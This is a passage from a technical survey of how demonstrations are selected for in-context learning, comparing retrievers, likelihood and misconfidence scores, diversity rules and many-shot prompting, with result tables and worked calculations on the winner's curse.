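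There was a clearer sign of one when they selected from the low-quality collection. They ranked its sentence pairs by how similar the original and its translation were in meaning, and kept the top 11,000 to exclude bad translations. They then discarded the top 1,000 because the most similar pairs tended to be uninformative.

### Training a retriever on answer probabilities

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a small retriever to predict which demonstrations would make the right answer most probable. Their method, EPR, has five steps, and at each one the selector can lose sight of the true objective:

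1. Take a training question x with gold answer y, and retrieve 50 candidates whose outputs share the most words with y. A helpful demonstration with a different-looking output never gets a score.
2. Put each candidate e in front of x and have a language model compute p(y | e, x). This probability can rise without y becoming the model's output.
3. Label the five highest-scoring candidates as positive and the five lowest as negative. These labels are relative, so the model may answer wrongly even with a positive candidate.
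4. Train two small encoders, one for questions and one for demonstrations, to place each question near its positives. The question encoder gets x without y, so it has to infer which demonstrations would favour an unknown answer.
5. For a new question, retrieve the nearest demonstrations, as many as fit in the prompt. The labels came from testing demonstrations singly, but the model now gets several together.

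In step 4, closeness is the inner product of the two vectors, s(x, e) = E_X(x)·E_P(e). Training lowers the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,e^{+})}}{e^{s(x,e^{+})}+\sum_{j}e^{s(x,e_j^{-})}}$$

where e⁺ is a positive candidate and the e_j⁻ are negatives. The loss is small when the positive's inner product is much larger than the others. At test time, then, the inner product is an estimate of how a candidate would rank by answer probability, which is itself only an estimate of whether the answer will be right.

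Rubin and colleagues' results show roughly how much accuracy is lost with each estimate. In the BREAK task, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) has to split a complicated question into an ordered list of simple steps, with one demonstration in the prompt.

| How the demonstration is chosen | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.1 |
| Most words shared with the question | 15.2 |
| EPR | 23.0 |
| Highest probability of the gold answer | 33.3 |
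| Any candidate that leads to a correct output | 53.6 |

The last two rows require the gold answer, which a real selector wouldn't have. At least one candidate led to a correct output for 53.6% of questions, but the candidate with the highest answer probability did so for only 33.3%. Choosing by answer probability therefore loses about 20 points even when the answer is known, and the retriever's imperfect predictions lose about 10 more. Training the retriever better would recover at most those 10 points unless the score changed too.

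The demonstration that gives the right answer the highest probability can still lead the model to output a wrong one. Suppose the right answer has two tokens. With demonstration A, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6. Each is the most probable choice, so the model outputs the right answer, which has a probability of 0.36. With demonstration B, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.45, which raises the probability of the right answer to about 0.45. But another token has a probability of 0.55 in the second position, so the model outputs a wrong answer. On BREAK, an output can also be correct without matching the gold answer word for word, and the score does not account for this.

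Even so, EPR worked well. With as many demonstrations as fitted in the prompt, it scored 31.9% on BREAK, against 26.0% for word overlap and 1.7% for random choice. On MTOP, where the model turns spoken-style commands into formal queries, the figures were 64.2%, 52.9% and 7.3%. The scoring model can also differ from the one that answers. GPT-J got 31.5% of a BREAK sample right with a retriever trained on GPT-Neo's probabilities, and 33.6% with one trained on its own.

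### Guessing the answer in order to find examples

EPR succeeded on MTOP partly because it retrieved examples whose outputs already had the right structure. Rubin and colleagues compared the structure of GPT-Neo's outputs with that of the example outputs in the prompt, ignoring details such as names. The structure matched an example's for 84.5% of commands, and 71.6% of those outputs were correct. Only 23.4% of outputs with a new structure were correct.

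Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the group that built KATE) argue in *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* that retrievers like EPR learn to do this. They found that in EPR's training data, the positive candidates had outputs much more like the gold answer than the negative ones did. Training places each question near its positives, so questions with similar answers end up close together. A new question's position therefore effectively predicts its answer, and the retriever fetches examples with that kind of answer. As expected, the examples EPR chose had outputs more like the gold answer than examples chosen at random, by word overlap or by an ordinary encoder, especially in classification.

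If guessing the answer is what matters, a retriever trained only to predict answers should also work. Liu and colleagues built one, TTF, by fine-tuning an encoder on the pool's labels, without using answer probabilities from a language model. The table gives average accuracy with GPT-Neo on five tasks with a fixed set of answers and five in which the model writes the output.

| Selector | Choosing an answer | Writing an output |
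|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary encoder | 47.9 | 45.5 |
| EPR | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| TTF | 61.1 | 48.8 |

(For EPR on one of the writing tasks, turning requests into shell commands, the paper prints 77.87. A figure of about 55.0 would fit its average.)

TTF beat EPR on tasks where the model chooses among fixed answers, so the answer probabilities added nothing there that the labels couldn't supply. EPR was still ahead by almost 5 points on the writing tasks, so guessing the answer explains only part of its success. However, TTF also used a different encoder for the writing tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

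In the copying formula, such a retriever raises q, the chance that a demonstration's answer is right for the new question. This works as long as the guess is good, but a wrong guess fills the prompt with examples of the wrong answer, which all push the model towards it. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, EPR scored 38.7%, which was better than the ordinary encoder's 35.9% but worse than the 42.3% for random demonstrations and TTF's 47.8%.

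It also explains why these retrievers transfer badly. Learning which reviews are negative does little to help a retriever choose examples for writing shell commands. When Liu and colleagues trained EPR on one task and used it on another, it generally did worse than a label-free selector that combined similarities from several encoder layers. The gap was largest when EPR was transferred between tasks with fixed answers and tasks that required writing.

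Song and colleagues describe three later methods that change the training signal. UDR trains one retriever on many tasks, GenICL learns from a language model's preferences among demonstrations, and DiSP trains small models to judge whether a set of demonstrations will succeed. In their comparison on five classification tasks, DiSP scored lower on average than plain similarity for three of four open models. They were testing DiSP as a rival to their own method and limited it to 20 candidates per question, so its developers might get better results.

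### Scores that don't need the answer

The method that ranks candidates by the probability of the new question was a baseline for EPR. It scored 7.7% on BREAK and 18.1% on MTOP, better than random choice but far below word overlap. It took so much computation that it could rank only 200 randomly drawn candidates, while word overlap could search the whole training set, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good the score itself is.

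Cross-entropy difference, a method Iter and colleagues published in 2023, also uses the probability of the question. It fine-tunes a small language model on a demonstration and measures how much this raises the probability the model assigns to the new question. The demonstration that raises it most ranks first. A large increase shows that the demonstration and the question are alike in some way the model can learn, but the likeness may be in topic or style, as with cosine similarity.

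A third method, ConE, reorders similar demonstrations by conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the answering model is, and prefers the lowest. Song and colleagues tested it by choosing four demonstrations from 20 candidates. Compared with taking the four most similar, ConE changed average accuracy by −0.4, +0.3, −2.5 and −0.7 points for four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Individual results varied more, with ConE raising Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy at classifying questions by 6 points and lowering Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another by about 6. Low uncertainty is useful only when the model favours the right answer, which the score does not measure.

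### Two proxies for choosing explanations

Ye and Durrett compared a likelihood score with a rough measure of accuracy. Each task had eight or nine demonstrations, each with up to eight model-written explanations, and they wanted the best combination. To compute the likelihood score, they placed one demonstration, with its explanation, before another demonstration's question and measured the probability the model assigned to the second demonstration's explanation and answer. They then summed the log probabilities over all such pairs. To compute the accuracy score, they tested each demonstration alone on 256 new questions, using the model's majority vote over many prompts in place of gold answers.

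To see whether these scores led to good combinations, they recorded the best true accuracy among the 16 highest-scoring combinations and among 16 random ones.

| Dataset | Random | Likelihood | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 66.0 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| ECQA, everyday knowledge | 78.6 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| E-SNLI, relations between sentences | 80.1 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step yes-or-no | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

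Neither score beat random choice on every dataset. Choosing by likelihood did 3.6 points worse than random choice on E-SNLI, and choosing by the accuracy score did 1.6 points worse on StrategyQA. These are the best results out of 16, not averages, so a score could look good here even if most of its choices were poor.

The two failures seem to have different causes. On E-SNLI, the likelihood score used only the nine demonstrations, and Ye and Durrett suspect that these were unlike the test questions. On StrategyQA, nearly every demonstration used alone gave an accuracy below 50%, worse than a coin toss, so its score did little to predict how it would perform alongside seven others. To remedy this, Ye and Durrett took promising combinations from both scores and compared them on the new questions with the full prompt. This raised accuracy by 3.4 to 7.6 points over the original explanations on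 three datasets, but by only 0.3 on StrategyQA.

### Confident and wrong

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a model which is confident and right on some long sequences must be wrong on others where its perplexity is almost as low. The task is copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof applies to a broad class of transformers, the design behind most language models, and goes roughly as follows:

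1. Suppose the model copies a certain string correctly at every length, always giving the right digit a probability clearly above one half.
2. In a long enough input, changing one digit barely alters the model's output probabilities. This is an earlier theorem about these transformers.
3. After such a change, the model therefore still produces the original string, which is now wrong at one position.
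4. Perplexity averages over all positions, so as the string gets longer, the penalty for that one error shrinks towards nothing.

Suppose a copy of 1,000 digits has one digit changed, and the model gives each of the 999 correct digits a probability of 0.999 and the changed digit a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.001 for a perfect copy. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend, with some noise, in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

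The theorem is about choosing between models, and it doesn't show how often a selector of demonstrations would go wrong. But the problem of a single important error also arises in choosing demonstrations when the solutions are long. Suppose a demonstration matches the style of a 200-token gold solution and so makes each token 5% more probable. That adds 200 × ln 1.05, or about 9.8, to the solution's log-probability. If the same demonstration lowers the probability of one crucial number from 0.9 to 0.001, that subtracts only 6.8. The score goes up, but the model gets the calculation wrong. Scoring only the final answer avoids this, although the model then has to write its reasoning first.

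Their second argument applies even to one-word answers. If a model is right on a share a of yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, the logarithm of its perplexity is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

The same formula applies to one model with two different prompts. Suppose that with demonstration set A, the model gets 80% right and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.7. With set B, it gets 85% right and gives each answer a probability of 0.99. The formula gives a loss of 0.53 for A and 0.70 for B, so a likelihood score ranks A higher, even though A is less accurate, because the model is so confident in its few wrong answers with B. A developer who has the gold answers could also count correct answers and check whether the two measures agree.

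Veličković and colleagues also tracked a small model as it learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones. On strings of the length it had trained on, log-perplexity and accuracy correlated at −0.94 across stages of training. On much longer strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate stage had one of the worst perplexities. A likelihood score that works on practice questions may also fail on questions of a different kind, though nobody seems to have tested this with demonstrations.

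### Choosing examples the model gets wrong

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, prefer demonstrations whose own labels the model finds improbable. Their reasoning is that an example the model already gets right teaches it little. For an example with input x_i and label y_i, and an initial prompt P_0, the misconfidence is

$$\psi=\frac{\max_{y\neq y_i}p(y\mid x_i,P_0)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,P_0)}$$

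If a comment's correct label is "hateful" and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.2 and "not hateful" 0.8, ψ is 4. If the two probabilities were swapped, ψ would be 0.25.

This result doesn't contradict EPR, which measures how a demonstration changes the probability of another question's answer. An example with an improbable label may well make other answers more probable. The result also agrees with an earlier one on ambiguous labels, where demonstrations that the model had misclassified brought the largest gains.

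The method starts with 16 random demonstrations, computes ψ for a pool of about 500, and replaces half the prompt with the eight highest-scoring examples. Xu and Zhang tested it with GPT-3.5 on 13 classification tasks in five groups. Its average accuracy was 80.0%, against 71.2% for random demonstrations and 74.5% for similar ones. They also tried filling the whole prompt by misconfidence, which gives three levels of selection pressure:

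| Task group | None of 16 | 8 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, language understanding | 76.6 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Ethos, hate speech | 70.7 | 82.2 | 71.8 |
| TweetEval, tweets | 64.5 | 71.6 | 66.5 |
| HateSpeech18, forum posts | 74.2 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| Poem Sentiment | 70.2 | 78.9 | 70.2 |

In four of the five groups, accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points and then fell almost back to the random baseline, so a test of selecting entirely by misconfidence would have made the score look useless. This is one of the clearest cases of a demonstration score that works in moderation but fails when a selector relies on it completely.

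Xu and Zhang attribute the fall to label imbalance. The model's confident errors tend to lean in one direction, so most of the top-ranked examples can share the same label. The eight random demonstrations keep the other labels in the prompt. GLUE, the only group with well-balanced labels, lost just 0.6 points. Selecting the highest-scoring examples from each label separately might avoid the fall, and would test whether balance is the whole explanation.

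Annotation errors are another possible cause. If someone has labelled a friendly comment as hateful, a good model will give that label a very low probability, and the comment will rank near the top. The highest-scoring examples could include many mislabelled ones, even if the pool contains few. Their share could grow as models improve and make fewer real errors. A developer could check for this in a few minutes by reading the top-ranked examples before using them.

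## Scoring examples singly when they act as a set

Most selectors score each demonstration separately, keep the top k, and give them to the model together. EPR also learned from demonstrations tested one at a time. When Xu and Zhang filled a whole prompt with the examples that scored highest on misconfidence, accuracy fell, probably because most of them had the same label. Scoring examples separately can't detect this imbalance, since each one may be a good choice on its own.

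### A two-dimensional example

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers (a, b) and the right answer is 2a + 5b. The model doesn't know the weights 2 and 5, and has to infer them from two demonstrations. The new input is (0.8, 0.6), so the right answer is 4.6. The pool has three candidates:

| Candidate | Input | Answer | Cosine with the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.8 |
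| C | (0, 1) | 5 | 0.6 |

Top-2 retrieval picks A and B. They determine the first weight but not the second, so any rule of the form 2a + wb fits them. If the model uses the fitting rule with the lowest sum of squared weights, then w is 0 and the prediction is 1.6. A and C determine both weights, and with them the model predicts 4.6. The average cosine is 0.8 for the bad pair and 0.7 for the good one.

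A better score for single examples wouldn't necessarily help. Used alone, A leads to a prediction of 1.6 and C to 3.0, so C is more useful. If the pool held two copies of C and one of A, a selector with perfect scores for single examples would choose both copies of C, and the model would still predict 3.0.

An obvious remedy is to choose examples one at a time and give credit for being unlike those already chosen. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, tested a rule of this kind. If q is the question and S the set chosen so far, the next example is the x with the highest value of

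$$\alpha\cos(x,q)+(1-\alpha)\Big(1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\cos(x,s)\Big)$$

The first pick depends on similarity alone. With α = 1/2, the rule picks A first. B then scores 0.4 and C scores 0.8, so the rule finds the good pair. If α were above 5/6, it would pick the duplicate instead.

### What the theory proves

Xiao and colleagues also prove that variety can help, under strong assumptions. They assume that each input is a list of zeros and ones marking which skills it needs, and that the answer is the sum of unknown weights for those skills. They also assume that the model always uses the smallest rule that fits its demonstrations. Earlier researchers found that transformers behave this way after training on noiseless linear problems, but film reviews and algebra are very different from those problems. Both theorems are about choosing two demonstrations.

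In the first theorem, each of the most similar examples has half the skills needed to answer the question. Two of them together cover all the skills if they have none in common. The mixed rule always finds such a pair, while selecting by similarity alone rarely does, so the mixed rule has a lower expected error for every α between 0 and 1.

In the second case, each of the most similar examples has all but one of the question's skills, plus one irrelevant skill. Choosing varied examples now helps mainly because their irrelevant skills differ, so the model doesn't attribute part of the answer to an irrelevant skill they share. The proof requires α, the weight on similarity, to be at least 1 − 1/l, where l is the number of skills in the question. For a question with ten skills, that is 90%.

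In both cases the pool contains every possible example, so many candidates tie for most similar, and a selector can choose a varied set without giving up any similarity. With ten skills in the second case, breaking the ties at random gives a fully varied pair 86% of the time. The theorems therefore don't show how much similarity to give up for variety, which is the usual problem in a real pool.

### When variety helps

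To study that problem, Xiao and colleagues compared four selectors on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. "Varied subset" first picks 100 examples that are as unlike each other as possible, then takes those nearest to the question. "Mixed" is the rule above with α = 1/2. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, with four demonstrations per prompt.

| Task | Random | Most similar | Varied subset | Mixed |
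|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film review sentiment | 91.9 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 71.9 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| GeoQuery, writing database queries | 12.8 | 61.4 | 35.0 | 71.0 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 76.6 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |

The large gain was on GeoQuery, where the mixed rule beat similarity by almost 10 points. A database query often combines several parts, and different examples can show how to write each part. The gain was 5.1 points on questions that a fine-tuned model could answer without demonstrations, and 10.7 on those it got wrong. But too much variety hurt performance, with the varied subset scoring 26 points below similarity.

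On other tasks, the case for variety is weaker than the paper suggests. It lists mathematics among the tasks that benefit, but on GSM8K all four selectors scored within 0.3 points of each other. On SQuAD the most similar examples did worse than random ones, probably because the model picked up irrelevant details from passages that resembled the question's. With only one demonstration, the most similar examples were already 2.3 points behind on average, and removing irrelevant text from the passages shrank that gap to about 0.5 points. Redundancy can't be the main reason for the gap, because a single demonstration can't duplicate anything.

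Variety may be more useful when the pool doesn't match the questions. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the most similar examples scored 48.7% and random ones 46.4% when the pool came from the same dataset. When the pool was GSM8K, which is easier, the most similar examples scored 47.3%, random ones 47.6%, and the varied subset 48.2%. Each figure is an average of eight results; the averages printed in the paper are too high because they divide the same totals by six. The differences are small, but they suggest that similarity loses its advantage when the pool contains no close match.

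### Choosing again after seeing the model's reasoning

Qin and colleagues get variety by changing what the selector searches for. Their method, Iterative Demonstration Selection, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to reason through the question without demonstrations.
2. Retrieve the four training examples closest to that reasoning.
3. Ask again with those examples, and keep the answer and the new reasoning.
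4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are three answers, then take the majority.

On six datasets, GPT-3.5 averaged 69.8% with the iterative method, 68.1% with similar examples and 67.9% with random ones. All three methods took a vote over three answers. This larger experiment gives much firmer evidence on CommonsenseQA than the 100-question pilot. Random examples scored 77.0% and similar ones 74.5%, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs, while the iterative method scored 78.1%.

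An error from the pilot shows how similar examples can mislead a model. The question was which place John would find hardest to dust, and all four retrieved demonstrations were about dust. The answer to the last one was "most buildings", which was also an option for the new question, and GPT-3.5 chose it instead of the correct answer, the attic. The other three demonstrations had added little except to steer the model further towards the wrong topic.

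However, it isn't clear that variety explains the gain from iteration. The four examples in each prompt are all neighbours of the same piece of reasoning, so they may still repeat each other. The variety comes mostly from changing the examples between rounds. Even with a single round, the method beat selection by similarity, so searching by reasoning instead of by question seems to help even without iteration.

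### Scoring each example given the others

A more direct approach is to score each candidate together with the demonstrations already chosen. In *Se²*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to do this. For a training question with a known answer, they sampled 50 candidates (more for some tasks) and measured how much each helped GPT-Neo answer correctly. They added one of the better candidates to the prompt, then sampled again and scored the new candidates with that example in place. Three rounds gave them training data for choosing a first, second and third example. At test time, the retriever keeps the three best partial sequences of examples at each step.

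Across 23 tasks, Se² achieved a 42% relative improvement over random choice. The comparison with UPRISE is more informative, because that retriever has encoders of the same size but learns from single examples. Se² scored 70.8 to UPRISE's 66.2 on judging how sentences relate to each other, and 75.2 to 71.9 on sentiment, but both scored 48.9 on question answering.

Most of this advantage probably doesn't come from composing a better set. Liu and colleagues also tested both methods on 17 tasks with different numbers of demonstrations. With GPT-Neo, Se² led UPRISE by 2.2 points with one demonstration and by 2.7 with four. With LLaMA2-7B, a model more than twice as large, the lead shrank from 2.4 points to 1.9. A selector can't benefit from how examples relate when it picks only one, so the extra training data may have taught Se² to recognise good single examples.

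### Covering the topics of a question

Topic coverage has better evidence that the set itself matters. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, built a selector called TopicK, which predicts the topics a question needs and the topics each example covers. It also estimates how well the model knows each topic, from its accuracy on the pool without demonstrations. The main part of an example's score is

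$$r(x,d)=\sum_{t}\frac{(\text{need for topic }t)\times(\text{coverage by }d)}{\text{model's knowledge of }t}$$

After each pick, TopicK counts only the coverage that the chosen examples don't already provide. In one test, the question asked for the name of organisms that mainly eat plants. The need for "omnivore" was slightly higher than for "herbivore", at 0.90 against 0.87, but the model knew less about herbivores. TopicK divides need by the model's knowledge, which gives 1.06 for omnivore and 1.16 for herbivore. After a first example about carnivores, it therefore chose one about herbivores, then one about omnivores. A selector based on uncertainty instead picked a second example about carnivores.

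Given eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 80.2% over six datasets with TopicK, 77.8% with examples chosen by similarity and 71.3% with random ones. ConE reached 79.4% here but did no better than similarity in the test by Song and colleagues, so results for these methods depend on the setup.

Kweon and colleagues also tested TopicK without the rule that only new coverage counts, leaving everything else unchanged. On a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points on CommonsenseQA, 1.0 on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and 1.7 on medical exam questions. The full method beat similarity-based selection by 2.0 to 3.1 points on these datasets, so avoiding repetition accounted for roughly half of the gain or more.

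### A learned selector for images

A selector can learn from results how much variety to seek, without an engineer writing a rule for it. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (Lee, Lin and Diao, 2026) trained one with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to a reward. The selector starts with the image nearest to the question and adds others one by one, and the reward for each addition is the reduction in the model's error. It learned to pick images less like those already in the prompt, while nearest-neighbour search often returned near duplicates. When the question was about a deliberately blurred photograph, the nearest images were all damaged versions of the same photograph. The learned selector also included the undamaged original and other photographs with different kinds of damage.

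The table shows the average error of Gemma 3 4B with eight demonstrations, so lower is better. Age is in years, and the other tasks use rating scales.

| Task | No examples | Random | Nearest | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a photograph | 6.10 | 14.86 | 7.61 | 7.05 |
| Quality of damaged images | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Quality of ordinary photographs | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
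| Beauty of photographs | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The learned selector beat nearest neighbours on the first three tasks and lost on the last two. Lee and colleagues conclude that variety helps with factual judgements, while similarity is better for matters of taste. That may be right, but the quality scores for ordinary photographs also come from people's ratings, so the line between fact and taste isn't obvious. For age and for ordinary photographs, the model did best with no examples, which a comparison of selectors alone would not show. Order also mattered, since shuffling the learned selector's eight examples reduced the error on age from 7.05 to 6.51, a change about as large as the selector's lead over nearest neighbours.

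Variety is also a proxy score, so optimising it can fail too. If a formula rewards being unlike the other examples, the oddest items in the pool score highest, such as a blank post or a review in the wrong language. On GeoQuery, some variety helped, but more did great harm. The selectors there used different procedures, so their results don't show how accuracy changes with selection pressure alone. A developer could test this by lowering α in steps and measuring accuracy at each one.

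### Selectors that lose to random choice

A more elaborate selector does not always improve on random choice. Shu and Du (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for LLM In-Context Learning*, ran six methods on five datasets with Llama 3 8B, using 4, 8, 10 or 20 demonstrations, which gives 20 comparisons with random choice for each method.

| Method | Comparisons lost to random |
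|---|---|
| Similarity (top-k) | 0 of 20 |
| LLM Retriever, trained on answer probabilities | 0 of 20 |
| UPRISE | 1 of 20 |
| Concept-based selection | 3 of 20 |
| Rethinking Demonstrations, direct | 10 of 20 |
| Rethinking Demonstrations, channel | 11 of 20 |

Four of the six methods lost at least once. But the two with the most losses come from a study of why demonstrations work, and they differ only in whether the input or the label comes first. On one task with two possible answers, the direct version got 34 to 36% right, far worse than guessing. A poor choice of examples is unlikely to cause that, so the cause may be the prompt format or the code.

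The random baseline also looks too weak. It scored 27 to 29% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, while Xiao and colleagues got 71% from a closely related model with four random examples. Shu and Du ran similarity and random choice with the same software, so that comparison is the most trustworthy. Similarity was ahead by 8.7 points on average. This is good evidence for similarity as a baseline, but only weak evidence that the other methods fail.

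### Prompts with hundreds of examples

The choice of examples matters less when a prompt holds hundreds of them. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured this on BANKING77, the dataset where similarity helped most. Retrieving demonstrations by shared words beat choosing them at random by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

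Simple arithmetic explains much of the change. The pool had about 10,000 examples, so a random set of 1,500 has a 15% chance of including any particular one. The chance that it includes at least one of the ten nearest to the question is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, compared with 0.1% for a single random example. A random set of 1,500 also has about 19 examples of each of the 77 intents. As the retrieved set grows, it has to include examples that are less similar to the question, so it differs less from a random set.

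Retrieval still beat random choice on the classification tasks. With the longest prompts, using one random set for every question scored 1.8 to 5 points lower than retrieval. On summarisation, retrieval sometimes did worse than random choice.

The order of examples in a long prompt can also lower accuracy, whichever examples are chosen. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label, accuracy on a task with 151 labels fell by 25.7 points. Random reordering had less effect as prompts grew longer, but when demonstrations include written-out reasoning, order matters more as examples are added.

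In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), researchers at KAIST and Google DeepMind tested selecting examples by similarity, variety and two measures of difficulty. They used 64 examples per prompt, 18 datasets and three models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Similarity was significantly better than random choice in 5 of the 54 combinations of dataset and model, variety in 7, and each measure of difficulty in 3.

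Of the 18 successes, 13 came from the 60 classification comparisons. The other 5 came from 156 comparisons in translation, summarisation and reasoning, about as many as chance would produce. A lack of significance doesn't prove that the methods are equal, especially for translation and summarisation, where the researchers ran each setup only three times. But they also retested the iterative method of Qin and colleagues, and its average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.004 of those for random choice on all four types of task.

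Random choice also saves computation when every question gets the same examples, because the model can process them once and store the results for reuse (caching). Choosing different examples for each question means the model has to process the whole prompt each time.

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* combines the two approaches. Each prompt contains the 20 examples most similar to the question, plus 30 to 180 random examples that stay the same for every question. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, this mixture consistently beat random choice and matched or beat the best alternative. A second version replaces the random examples with a varied set chosen by clustering.

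The design relies on the first few similar examples providing most of the gain in accuracy. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into 50 types, accuracy with similar examples barely changed after the first 50 examples, while accuracy with random ones was still rising between 150 and 200. On the other three datasets, accuracy with random examples was nearly as high as with similar ones by 200.

The saving is easy to estimate by counting the pairs of tokens that the model has to compare. Suppose a prompt has 200 examples of 100 tokens each, and the question is also 100 tokens long. Choosing all 200 by similarity requires about 20,100² comparisons, or 404 million, for every question. With 180 examples cached, the model has to process only 2,100 new tokens:

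$$18{,}000\times 2{,}100+2{,}100^2\approx 42\ \text{million}$$

The mixture therefore needs about a tenth of the comparisons. A fully random prompt, with all 200 examples cached, needs only about 2 million per question, so including the 20 similar examples still multiplies the number of comparisons by about 20. On tasks where random choice is nearly as accurate, an extra point or two may not justify the added computation.

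## Choosing examples by measured accuracy on a small test

A developer can avoid relying on a weak proxy by testing several sets of demonstrations on questions with known answers and keeping the set that produces the most correct answers. The robot study used much the same method, and its sets with the highest measured usefulness clearly beat the most similar ones. But accuracy on a small sample is also a noisy proxy, although its errors are easier to calculate.

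### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests 100 sets of demonstrations on 50 questions each. The sets' true accuracies average 70%, with a spread of 3 points. Chance gives each test result a further spread of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{50}}\approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points, more than twice the true spread. Together, the two give test scores a spread of √(3² + 6.5²), or about 7.1 points. The top score among 100 lies about 2.5 times that far up, so the winner appears about 18 points above average. True accuracy accounts for only 9/(9 + 42) of this lead, or 18%, so the winner is really about 3 points above average. The developer sees 88% on the test and gets 73% in use.

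Part of the top candidate's score is usually luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. When each set is tested on 1,000 questions, the winner's measured accuracy is about 8 points above average and its true accuracy is about 7 points above. That is close to the 7.5-point gain from picking the set that is truly best of the 100.

Even the small test is useful, because the set that scores highest on it is worse than an average set only about 13% of the time. But testing more sets isn't always the best use of a fixed budget, as the table shows for a budget of 5,000 model answers.

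| Sets tested | Questions per set | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17.9 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| 25 | 200 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 500 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The design with the most impressive winning score gives nearly the smallest true gain.

These figures assume that the sets' errors are independent, as if each set were tested on its own random questions. Developers normally test every set on the same questions, which reduces the inflation because an easy batch raises all the scores together without changing the ranking. Only questions that the model answers correctly with some sets and incorrectly with others can distort the ranking.

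There may be few such questions. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often random sets of demonstrations led to the right answer for each question. On MNLI, a test of how two sentences relate, Llama 3 8B got the same 63% of questions right and the same 26% wrong with almost any set. The paper's figures for two models and five datasets imply that question difficulty accounts for roughly half to five-sixths of the chance variation in a set's score. If it accounts for three-quarters in the 50-question example, the winner scores about 11 points above the average set but is truly about 5 points better. Its raw score can still be far from its true accuracy, because the 50 questions may be easy or hard overall.

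Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured this inflation in a working system. They optimised instructions rather than demonstrations, but the selection problem is the same. An automatic optimiser rewrote a research agent's prompts, and they kept the version that scored highest on 24 tasks. The score ran from 0 to 1 and mostly reflected how well the agent's citations supported its claims. The winning version gained 0.202 on those 24 tasks but only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. In two repeats, gains of 0.290 and 0.147 shrank to 0.130 and 0.112 on held-out tasks.

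Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but the 24 selection tasks shared no topics with the training tasks. Even on the exact questions the list covered, the prompt gained only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap mainly to choosing among noisy scores. Part of it also came from the starting prompt, which scored 0.672 on the 24 tasks and 0.702 on the 500, so any improvement on the small test looked larger than it was.

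### Choosing with five labelled examples

The problem is worst when labelled questions are scarce. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers often praised prompts for needing only a few examples, even though they had used many more to choose the wording. They tested what happens when a developer has only five labelled examples. Nine models, the largest being GPT-3, answered 41 kinds of factual question, such as where someone was born, with about 12 candidate wordings for each kind.

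Perez and colleagues tried two ways of scoring a wording using five examples. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures the probability of the right answer to the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. Minimum description length scores each example given only those before it, so it favours wordings that make the answers predictable early on. They averaged each score over all 120 orders of the five examples.

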